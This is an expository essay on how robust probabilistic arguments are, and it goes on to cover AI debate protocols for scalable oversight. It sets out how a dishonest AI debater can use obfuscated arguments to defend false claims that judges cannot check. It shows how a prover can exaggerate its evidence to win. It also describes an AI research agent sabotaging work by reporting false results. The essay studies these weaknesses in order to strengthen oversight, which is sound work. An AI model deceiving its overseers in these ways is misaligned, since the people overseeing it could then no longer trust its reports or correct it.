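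Conclusions from the same network can also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to errors in its probabilities. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, built a network from a survey of 464 people during Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown. One conclusion was that people who did not feel lonely probably used communication technology a lot for work. Only six parameters could reverse it, and each would have to change by a large amount. Another conclusion was that a very lonely person was probably 25 or older. It would reverse if either of two parameters moved outside a range 0.04 wide.

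It is hard to guess which parameters matter. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* includes a network about algae that gives one of two chlorophyll levels a probability of 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.06. That is too uncertain for a decision with a threshold of 0.55. Of the network's 43 parameters, the one most worth measuring more precisely concerns dissolved oxygen, not chlorophyll. Even cutting that parameter's variance to a tenth would only reduce the standard deviation of the chlorophyll probability to 0.054.

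### How hard the calculations are

Finding the most harmful combination of errors is much harder than testing one parameter. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (Kwisthout and van der Gaag, 2012) proves that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether changes of limited size to a chosen set of parameters can move a conclusion's probability by a given amount. This requires a search through combinations of changes and a new calculation of the conclusion's probability for each one, which can itself be hard. NP^PP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check quickly if it had instant answers to questions about probabilities in a network.

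Kwisthout and van der Gaag conclude that the problem is tractable only if the probabilities are easy to calculate and few parameters vary. In a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables, calculating a single probability is easy, but the search over many parameters is still NP-complete. Limiting the number of parameters without simplifying the network leaves the problem hard, because the probabilities are still hard to calculate.

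*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) proves that deciding whether given small changes move a conclusion's probability by less than a set amount is at least as hard as approximating that probability. In general, then, testing a conclusion's robustness first does not avoid the computation needed to work out the conclusion.

These results describe the worst case, and many practical calculations are fast. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli calculate a probability once and then work backwards to find the probability's slope with respect to every parameter. This took 0.18 seconds for the Pathfinder network, which has 97,851 parameters. They estimated that changing the parameters one at a time would take about two and a half hours. But these slopes describe small changes to individual parameters. An exact formula for n parameters that vary together can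 need 2^(n+1) constants, which is more than two billion for 30 parameters.

Same-decision probability is harder still to compute in theory. It is NP-hard even in naive Bayes networks, where the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues' program skips whole groups of outcomes when the remaining evidence is too weak to change the decision. It took 16 seconds on a network with 30 unseen variables and 1.6 billion combinations. It ran faster when the current probability was far from the threshold, so a decision with a wide margin is often easier to test than a close one.

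### Several estimators, or one model sampled repeatedly

All these tests require an estimate of how wrong the probabilities might be. If several people estimate the same probability separately, the spread of their answers gives some idea of the error. An analyst can also run the whole argument with each person's numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI risk disagreed so much that almost any threshold for action falls within the range of their estimates.

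Agreement among estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, because estimators can share an error. If each estimate's error has a standard deviation of s and any two errors have a correlation of r, the expected variance among the estimates is only s²(1 − r). The standard deviation among the estimates is then typically about 77% of s when the correlation is 0.4, and about 32% when it is 0.9. A bias that affects every estimate equally does not change the spread.

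Repeated samples from one language model show how much its answers vary by chance and which subclaims it answers inconsistently. If the verdict changes from sample to sample, the conclusion is fragile, at least for that model. But consistent answers can all be wrong. In Rodman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's median estimate after a positive stress test was at least 58 percentage points too high. If its 100 answers had a standard deviation of five points, averaging them would pin down GPT-4's typical answer to within about half a point, but the average would be no closer to the truth.

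Taking more samples from a model gives a better estimate of its typical answer but doesn't bring that answer closer to the truth. Rewording the question or using a different model can reveal errors that repetition misses, though different models share many errors. Measuring the shared errors requires comparing the models' answers with known correct answers.

### Errors in the structure of the argument

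Changing the numbers in an argument doesn't test whether its structure is right. Suppose a routine software update occurs in 25% of the periods without an intrusion and sets off all four sensors. The probability of an intrusion after two reports from the stronger sensors is then 0.52 instead of 0.74, and the operator should not raise the alarm. The decision to raise it passed all three tests almost perfectly because none of them included updates.

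Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such errors matter most for very small risks. A calculated risk is valid only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability of an event is

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose engineers calculate that a dam has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam fails in that case, the total risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the calculated figure. Doubling the calculated figure would hardly change the total. If the engineers had calculated a risk of 30%, the same chance of a flaw would make almost no difference.

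The two new numbers in this calculation are rough guesses, and a sensitivity analysis of the original argument does not provide them. Analysts can compare several structures, as statisticians did in Lucia de Berk's case, but only structures that someone has thought of. A record of how often similar arguments turned out to be flawed gives at least a rough figure for the risk from structures no one has thought of.

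### Which topics offer independent evidence

Many robust arguments depend on independence, a structural assumption that is especially hard to check. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns, like the forum note, that pieces of evidence may share a hidden source. It adds that human judges' biases are correlated with one another and over time.

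The agenda lists five open questions about this:

- How can people tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent? The answer may differ between experimental data and abstract argument.
- Which definition of independence do the proofs about oversight methods require, and would a weaker one be enough?
- For which topics does enough independent evidence exist, and how could researchers test this?
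- Could the oversight methods themselves settle disputes about independence?
- Do methods based more directly on Bayesian reasoning need less independence?

The third question is the most relevant to whether anyone can know beforehand that a topic allows robust arguments. Testing it requires past cases with known answers, but a topic with many such cases may need oversight least. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) raise the more basic question of whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence can accurately tell if they are independent.

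In the discussion of that article, the researcher Jacob Pfau proposed a dataset of "proof advice" problems to measure how often people or AI systems can find stable arguments. A typical question would be whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Two debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. Checking whether a proof is valid doesn't settle the question, because a dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, much as a researcher does when recommending an approach.

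The textbook provides a definite answer, so researchers could count how often the honest debater finds a stable argument for it. Pfau intended such problems as a stand-in for general research advice, but acknowledged that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence here. Two reasons a proof seems natural may both come from the same mathematical habits. Success on textbook proofs would also be weak evidence about topics such as medicine or law.

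Researchers in this area do not yet know how common robust arguments are across real questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in June 2025 that their work did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and neither they nor AISI cites a measurement. In the same discussion, Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with people, said that questions without a compact and stable argument were easy to find but might be rare. Her debaters had run into unstable arguments, possibly because they had not used independent lines of evidence enough.

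The closest measurements come from projects that gave the same data to different analysts. But even when the analysts agree on a claim, it may depend on a flaw in their shared data. A claim they disagree on may still have a robust argument based on other evidence.

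## Why debate between AI systems requires stable arguments

In the cases so far, hardly anyone made an argument fragile on purpose. But in a debate, an AI system chooses the argument for the answer it defends, so a dishonest system can choose one with a flaw that nobody can find.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first replies by tracing the function's steps, and the second disputes a single call to an outside library. In the end they disagree only about which version of that library the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

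### Recursive debate

A debate of this kind is recursive, because each round moves the dispute to a smaller claim:

1. The prover, which defends an answer, splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it, and says which of them are true.
2. The opponent picks a subclaim where it thinks the prover is wrong.
3. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the two systems continue until they reach a statement simple enough for a person to judge.
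4. The prover wins if the person agrees with it about that statement.

The prover has to write out very little of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why, for an AI system whose own steps are too large for people to follow. Suppose the system solves a problem in 100 steps, and a person could follow each one only if it were expanded into 100 smaller steps. The full argument then has 10,000 steps, but the prover writes out only 200, its own 100 plus the 100 smaller steps for the one that the opponent disputes. With five levels, it writes out 500 steps instead of 10 billion.

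Debate saves the judge work only if the opponent knows which step to dispute. The 2018 theory guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

An opponent with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from the Miller–Rabin test that it is not prime. A dishonest prover claims that it is prime anyway, splits the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

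One of those ten claims is false, but finding it is part of factoring the number, and no known method can do that for a number of this size. The opponent can only guess. The prover then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the opponent guesses again. The chance of guessing right every time is less than 1 in 10^300. So the human judge almost certainly ends up checking a true statement, that a particular number does not divide RSA-2048, and the prover wins. Questioning the prover would not help, because it doesn't know where the error is either.

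Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running into it in debates between people about physics. They also gave a recipe for defending any false claim F in formal logic. The prover picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The prover can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, so checking one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

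A judge can't side with an opponent just because it says there is an error somewhere. An honest prover might show that RSA-2048 is composite by proving that a primality test works, and a dishonest opponent could reply that the proof contains a mistake it can't locate. Barnes and Christiano point out that this debate looks much the same to the judge as one with a dishonest prover, since every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. For RSA-2048, the honest prover could probably explain that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor, but Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in their physics debates. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong.

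### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. The opponent, now called the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is, and the prover chooses which one to pursue. The rules in the July 2026 version of their paper work as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
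2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution for the subclaims, which is a probability for every combination of true and false. A random draw selects one combination, and the aggregation rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the claim.
4. The difference between that verdict and the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the round's stake, is the prover's gain if it named the right direction and its loss if it named the wrong one. The average gain is zero if the estimator's new probabilities agree with its earlier one.
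5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim and the probability the estimator gave it.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw. The prover must supply the evidence for this judgement without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to what came before.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity the designers allow at each step. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, the stakes are 1/64 for the first answer, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two rounds, and 1 for the human judgement.

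### Where stability enters

Suppose the correct answer is yes, the prover says so, and a dishonest estimator gives "yes" a probability of 0. The prover misses the first reward, so the lie saves the estimator 1/64, or about 0.016. The estimator then has to either contradict its first estimate or make further errors consistent with it.

If ρ is 4, the estimator must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some subclaim to keep rating the claim false. The prover picks that subclaim, and to stay consistent for another round, the estimator must be wrong by at least 0.0625 about one of its own subclaims. The person's judgement then exposes that error. The errors shrink by a factor of 4 while the stakes grow by a factor of 4, so the estimator loses 0.0625 whichever round exposes the lie, four times what it saved by lying.

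Now suppose that each claim rests on ten subclaims that must all hold, and that all of them do. The estimator assigns probabilities as if exactly one of the ten were false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives the claim a probability of 0 but each subclaim a probability of 0.9, which is off by only 0.1. The opponent who falsified one launch report at a time used the same trick. No subclaim has a larger error for the prover to pursue. If the estimator does the same in the next round, its errors shrink to 0.01.

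| When the lie comes out | Stake | Smallest error, ρ = 4 | Cost to the estimator | Error with ten subclaims that must all hold | Cost to the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/16 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Second round | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the ten-subclaim argument, an estimator that keeps up the lie until the end avoids a loss of 0.016 and then loses 0.01, so it does better by lying. The honest prover earns less than the 1/64 it would have earned against an honest estimator, even though its answer was right and its argument valid.

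Designers could allow for such arguments by setting ρ to 10, but the first stake would then be only 1/1,000. The estimator would need more precise probabilities to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones by such a small reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit on the computation required grows with the square of the precision, so the limit would be about 240 times higher.

The completeness theorem shows that a prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by answering honestly, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels. This holds however much computing power the estimator has.

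### Why dishonest answers lose without stability

The matching guarantee against dishonest provers, called soundness, does not require stability. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side can tell which. An honest estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. These are the same numbers the dishonest estimator gave in the previous example, but here they are the best estimates available.

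If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Saying that 0.9 is too high also averages zero, so the estimator defeats the obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every prover has a matching estimator whose probabilities it can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of true and false. Whenever the prover could detect a difference between the estimates and the truth, a small correction removes it. These corrections are a form of online gradient descent, and a standard result about that method limits how many are needed. A prover that always answers wrongly then earns no more than a small amount η, which the designers can reduce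 by giving the estimator more computing power.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it. The limit on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for 99, so the limit is useful only for short lists of subclaims.

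The theorem also assumes that the estimator can draw on the prover's abilities, as it could if both were copies of one model. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's article on the 2025 version, Irving accepted that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge who rejects every argument never accepts a false answer. In the same discussion, Barnes said she had always considered obfuscation a completeness problem, because a judge could get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. How much the protocol adds therefore depends on how many true answers have stable arguments.

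### The error in the 2025 version

The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The 2025 version defined stability by limiting errors in the conditional probability of each subclaim, given the truth values already drawn for the earlier ones. The 2026 version limits errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its overall probability.

In the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, the honest estimator says that exactly one is false, so the tenth has a marginal probability of 0.9 of being true. But if the random draw makes the first nine true, the tenth has a conditional probability of 0. Under the 2025 rules, the prover could pick the tenth subclaim at that point and say that 0 is too low. The draw doesn't depend on which subclaim is actually false, so the tenth would still be true nine times out of ten, and the dishonest prover would gain 0.9 times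 the stake on average.

The estimator could avoid this by treating the subclaims as independent and giving each a probability of 0.9. The whole claim would then have a probability of 0.35, even though both sides know it is false, and the prover would gain from that inconsistency instead. Under the 2026 rules, the probability in dispute is 0.9 regardless of the draw, so the prover gains nothing on average.

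The two versions also set different requirements for an honest argument. The 2025 theorem requires the error in a claim to be less than half the limit on the errors in its subclaims. The 2026 theorem lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each step, but it allows for correlated errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of its 25 subclaims are true, and all 25 are. Errors of 0.1 in the conditional probabilities can change the claim's probability by at most 0.00000016, while errors of 0.1 in the marginal probabilities can change it by 0.19. No argument could meet the 2025 requirement if it were applied to marginal probabilities, because ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose verdict can change.

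The first version also described a way to make unstable arguments stable. For each statement that a person would have to judge, the prover would find many independent pieces of supporting evidence, and a majority vote over them would replace the single judgement. The method adapts one that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The protocol could not check whether the evidence was independent, and if it was not, the vote could give a different answer from the judgement it replaced. Safety therefore depended on the evidence being independent, an assumption that the main theorem did not need.

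The 2026 version leaves this construction out, so the criticism of it in the forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* doesn't apply to the new theorem. A majority vote can still make an argument stable, as when 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the papers' errors no longer need to be independent. But the judge still has to be right that the claim holds if most of the papers are sound.

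### A protocol that rejects sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Everyone agrees in advance on a limit for ρ, and each round has three steps:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under the aggregation rule, these answers must lead to the prover's answer for the claim, or the prover loses.
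2. The second debater calculates ρ at those answers. If it is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining statement, and the prover loses if its answer is wrong.

An honest prover with a stable argument always wins, because it passes every check and its last answer is correct. If the prover's original answer is false, the second debater's pick works like a spot check guided by the dual weights, and selects another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover must then defend that answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, it is defending a false statement in front of the judge with probability at least ρ^−d, unless it has already lost.

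If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. An honest prover never loses, so one loss is enough to reject the answer, and about 4,700 debates catch a false answer 99% of the time. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion basic subclaims in the earlier example of five nested majority votes. But if each claim rests on ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ^d is 100,000, which is also the number of basic subclaims, so debate finds a single error no faster than checking basic subclaims at random.

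This protocol handles the RSA-2048 example. The dishonest argument is correct only if all ten ranges are free of factors, so its ρ is 10, and the second debater can reject it without looking for a factor. The honest argument is that the number fails the Miller–Rabin test with most bases, and its ρ is at most about 3. A judge with a computer can check the calculation for whichever base the second debater picks.

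An honest prover loses just as quickly if its only argument needs all ten of its subclaims to hold. Li and colleagues consider it natural to rule out such arguments when the basic judgements are fuzzy human ones, because people should be suspicious of an argument that one misjudgement could overturn.

### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for people's answers without knowing how they reach them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two basic subclaims are the same, any such protocol needs a number of answers proportional to ρ^d to tell reliably whether the conclusion is true.

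This holds even if the second debater is honest and can see the whole argument. The count includes answers this debater gets by predicting what a person would say. An earlier protocol needs only one answer from the judge, but its debaters must go through the full argument themselves.

Suppose a checker asks about m basic subclaims. The conclusion has many sensitive blocks of basic subclaims, and an opponent can choose one at random so that each subclaim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ^d. The checker's m questions therefore include a subclaim from the chosen block with probability at most m/ρ^d on average, so this bound must hold for at least one particular block. If the true answers in that block were all reversed, the conclusion would be reversed too, but the checker would not notice unless it asked about a subclaim in the block.

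The checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers to be right at least 90% of the time in both worlds. With ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), that is at least 820 answers. Repeating Li and colleagues' protocol achieves the same reliability with about 2,400.

Replacing the debate with a single AI system does not remove the need for robustness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has one prover convince a verifier that a computation involving human judgements is correct. One of its methods requires the result to survive errors in a small fraction of those judgements. According to Li and colleagues, this requirement is a special case of limiting ρ, in which every judgement has the same weight. If overturning the result takes errors in at least 10% of the judgements, ρ is at most 10. The other method assumes that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The lower bound doesn't cover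 that case, because the verifier knows more about the judgements than it could learn from a black box.

### How the guarantees compare

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | The prover | The second debater, at random |
| What the second debater must do | Give probabilities that the prover can't improve on | Calculate ρ and the dual weights |
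| True answer with a stable argument | The prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average | The prover can always win |
| True answer with only fragile arguments | No guarantee | The prover loses |
| False answer | A suitable estimator keeps the prover's average reward close to zero | The prover loses with probability at least ρ^−d |
| Where the guarantee against false answers applies | On average over many questions | On every question |

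The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions, so the estimator could be badly wrong about a rare type of question and still meet it. Li and colleagues' protocol instead gives the same chance of catching a false answer on every question.

The protocols also differ in when honesty is the best strategy. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover behaves, so the result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator for several steps after each change to the prover, to let it adapt. In Li and colleagues' protocol, each side does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable.

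Neither result shows that training will find these strategies, and both assume that the human judgements are correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few wrong judgements can do disproportionate harm during training. For some problems that a system could learn with only d mistakes under a perfect judge, k misjudged debates force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

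## What oversight by debate does with fragile questions

Both debate protocols can fail to accept a true answer. If an honest prover can find only fragile arguments for it, the prover loses under Li and colleagues' protocol and has no guaranteed reward in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this necessary, because their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for both are unstable. In the example with ten subclaims, the honest and dishonest estimators gave the same probabilities.

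### The cost of rejecting fragile arguments

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a protocol that gives no answer to unstable questions is safe, but not very useful if many of the relevant questions are unstable. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a prover may have to restate a vague question precisely before presenting any evidence, and a wrong restatement invalidates everything that follows.

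Training on debates also favours conclusions with many supports, even when a conclusion with fewer supports is more likely to be true. Suppose an AI system must recommend one of two experiments. Experiment A will work if at least three of five independent reasons hold, each with a probability of 0.75. Experiment B will work if four independent steps all hold, each with a probability of 0.98. B is slightly more likely to work (92% against 90%), but the argument for it has a ρ of 4, while the argument for A has a ρ of at most 3 whenever its conclusion is true. If the designers set the limit at 3, only a recommendation of A can win, and the system could learn to prefer such recommendations.

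A limit on ρ also gives a prover a reason to exaggerate its evidence. Suppose that 50 of 99 papers really support a drug, that a person can judge each paper directly, and that Li and colleagues' protocol has a limit of 4. An honest prover that claims 50 papers always loses, because ρ is 50, which is above the limit. A prover that claims 66 papers stays within the limit. Sixteen of its claims are false, but checking one claimed supporter at random exposes a false claim only 24% of the time. The prover therefore usually wins, and its conclusion is true, but it has greatly exaggerated the margin.

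The table gives the prover's average score if a win earns 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 point, and the prover must win every debate about the question.

| What the prover does | One debate | Three debates | Ten debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully claims 50 papers | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Claims 66 papers | +0.52 | −0.13 | −0.88 |
| Declines to answer, for 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three or more debates, declining is better than exaggerating. Without the option to decline, exaggerating is better than telling the truth, no matter how many debates there are.

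### Barnes's objection and Irving's replies

In the 2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, a reader asked what kind of claim might lack a stable argument. Beth Barnes replied that the definition of stability excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. She praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively.

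She thought her own examples from physics remained unsolved. The honest arguments in those debates were long, and an error in any one of many statements could undermine them. She saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or a better protocol might detect when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. For example, mathematicians who understand a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed step in its proof is right, so a judge could trust the proof even though it depends on every step.

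Geoffrey Irving agreed, and said that he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation. He also said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. Without that last requirement, anyone could make a problem look stable by rewriting it as an algebraic formula with many values that support one another, but the formula would be useless in a debate if the prover could not work out those values.

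Barnes pointed out that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly a judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest. In Li and colleagues' later protocol, for example, an argument with ten levels and a ρ of 2 at each is as hard to check as one with five levels and a ρ of 4 at each, because a single debate about either is guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer.

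Barnes was discussing the 2025 definition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since replaced. Under the 2026 definition, designers can accept an argument that depends on all its subclaims by setting ρ high enough. This is now practical for short arguments, but Barnes's objection still applies to long ones, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels.

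### A safety case as a fragile argument

The case for trusting a system trained by debate can itself be fragile. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Four claims must all hold:

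1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

If each of the four claims has a probability of 0.90, the union bound guarantees only a 60% probability that all four hold. Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three subclaims and the second into two, one of which requires three further conditions. This leaves at least nine statements that must hold. Even if each has a probability of 0.95, the bound guarantees only a 55% probability that all nine hold.

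One of the nine is stability, which requires that small changes in the probabilities not change the outcome of the full argument that debate abbreviates. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to support this condition, so they left its evidence blank. They also expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said there is reason for concern because many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

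Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from their sketch. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests that give the agent an opportunity to misbehave, or studies of its internal workings. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is, but a second argument adds nothing if it depends on the same mistaken assumption as the first.

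### Remedies and their prices

A prover can look for a different decomposition. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' programming example, an argument that every line of code is correct would be fragile, but the prover can supply many tests, so that the estimator can doubt any one of them and still conclude that the program probably works. This conclusion is weaker, because a program can pass many tests and still fail on an untested input.

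Another option is to write out the whole argument. An earlier protocol avoids obfuscation this way, but it requires much of the work that recursive debate saves. Writing out the argument also does not remove the need for robustness. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which one debater questions the other's probabilities, and it assumes that small errors in the human answers change the result by at most a limited multiple of their size.

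More evidence for each subclaim can help if the errors in that evidence are independent. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose ten conditions must all hold, and each human answer is wrong 10% of the time. With one answer per condition, the union bound on the conclusion's error rate is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. With nine independent answers per condition, each majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time, so the conclusion is wrong at most about 0.9% of the time.

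That improvement takes 90 answers instead of 10, and it disappears if the answers share a flaw. In the worst case, each majority of nine is wrong 18% of the time, and the extra answers raise the ρ of the whole argument from 10 to 18. Computer scientists have proved that error correction can make some unstable computations stable. AISI asks whether similar theorems could hold for arguments in ordinary language.

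Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims. Suppose a bridge is safe only if seven calculations and three judgements about soil, traffic and materials are all right. If the seven calculations have checked proofs and count as certain, ρ falls from 10 to 3. Someone still has to write the proofs and confirm that the formal statements describe the real bridge, and the three judgements are as uncertain as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide neatly into precise ones for Lean and fuzzier ones with stable arguments.

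If a computation already tolerates some wrong answers, a judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* describes a method in which the prover first commits to a full list of the questions it would ask people and their answers, using cryptography that prevents later changes. The prover then proves that its result follows from the list, and the verifier checks a random sample of the answers. If the result could be wrong only when more than 5% of the answers are wrong, 90 checks will expose a wrong result at least 99% of the time, whether the list has a thousand answers or a million.

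*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with users' ability to restore an AI system to a saved state. The verifier does this before each question, so the prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. The method fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset. In an experiment with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the verifier checked computations that used the classifier between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier itself used the classifier a median of about 76 times.

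Guan and colleagues set the chance of accepting a wrong result at about one in a trillion. With 76 random checks, the chance can be that low only if roughly 30% of the classifier's answers would have to be wrong to change the result. The experiment therefore used very robust computations and did not test how common such computations are. For fragile ones, *How to Avoid Debate* cites an impossibility result showing that the verifier has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them being correct and they are unpredictable.

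More repetitions allow a higher limit on ρ. Raising the limit from 4 to 10 increases the number of debates needed from about 16 to 100 for an argument with two levels, and from about 1,000 to 100,000 for one with five. Repeating debates can also lead to good work being rejected. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each of the agent's papers several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a sound paper has a 95% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, ten debates would reject about 40% of sound papers.

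Letting the prover abstain removes the pressure to exaggerate, provided there are enough debates that exaggerating would not benefit it. However, an AI system could also decline questions it can answer, and a judge might not be able to tell this apart from a real lack of stable arguments.

AISI suggests asking for honesty instead of correctness, so that a debate returns the model's best guess when certainty is impossible. Under its tentative definition, an answer is honest if small programs that use the model's own abilities can barely beat chance at distinguishing correct runs of the computation from incorrect ones. Nobody has yet worked out how far this would relax the stability requirement, and an honest answer can still be wrong. GPT-4 may have been giving its best guess when it estimated a 69% chance of heart disease after a positive stress test, but the correct figure was at most 11%.

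### What the experiments measured

The earliest of these experiments used people as debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the OpenAI project that ran them in late 2019. Two debaters argued over a short physics problem, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts, with one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

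The researchers had first planned to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate, but decided that honest debaters needed a clear, systematic advantage. Free-text debates did not give them one, even when capable judges spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters could evade questions or distract from the weak parts of their arguments. More structured debates reduced these problems, but obfuscated arguments then became a problem.

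Barnes and Christiano published two partly written honest arguments in 2020 that give some idea of stability, though they did not measure it. One argument had about 30 statements with less than half of it written. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final statement, which the researchers considered unreasonable. If 60 such statements must all hold and each independently has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.55.

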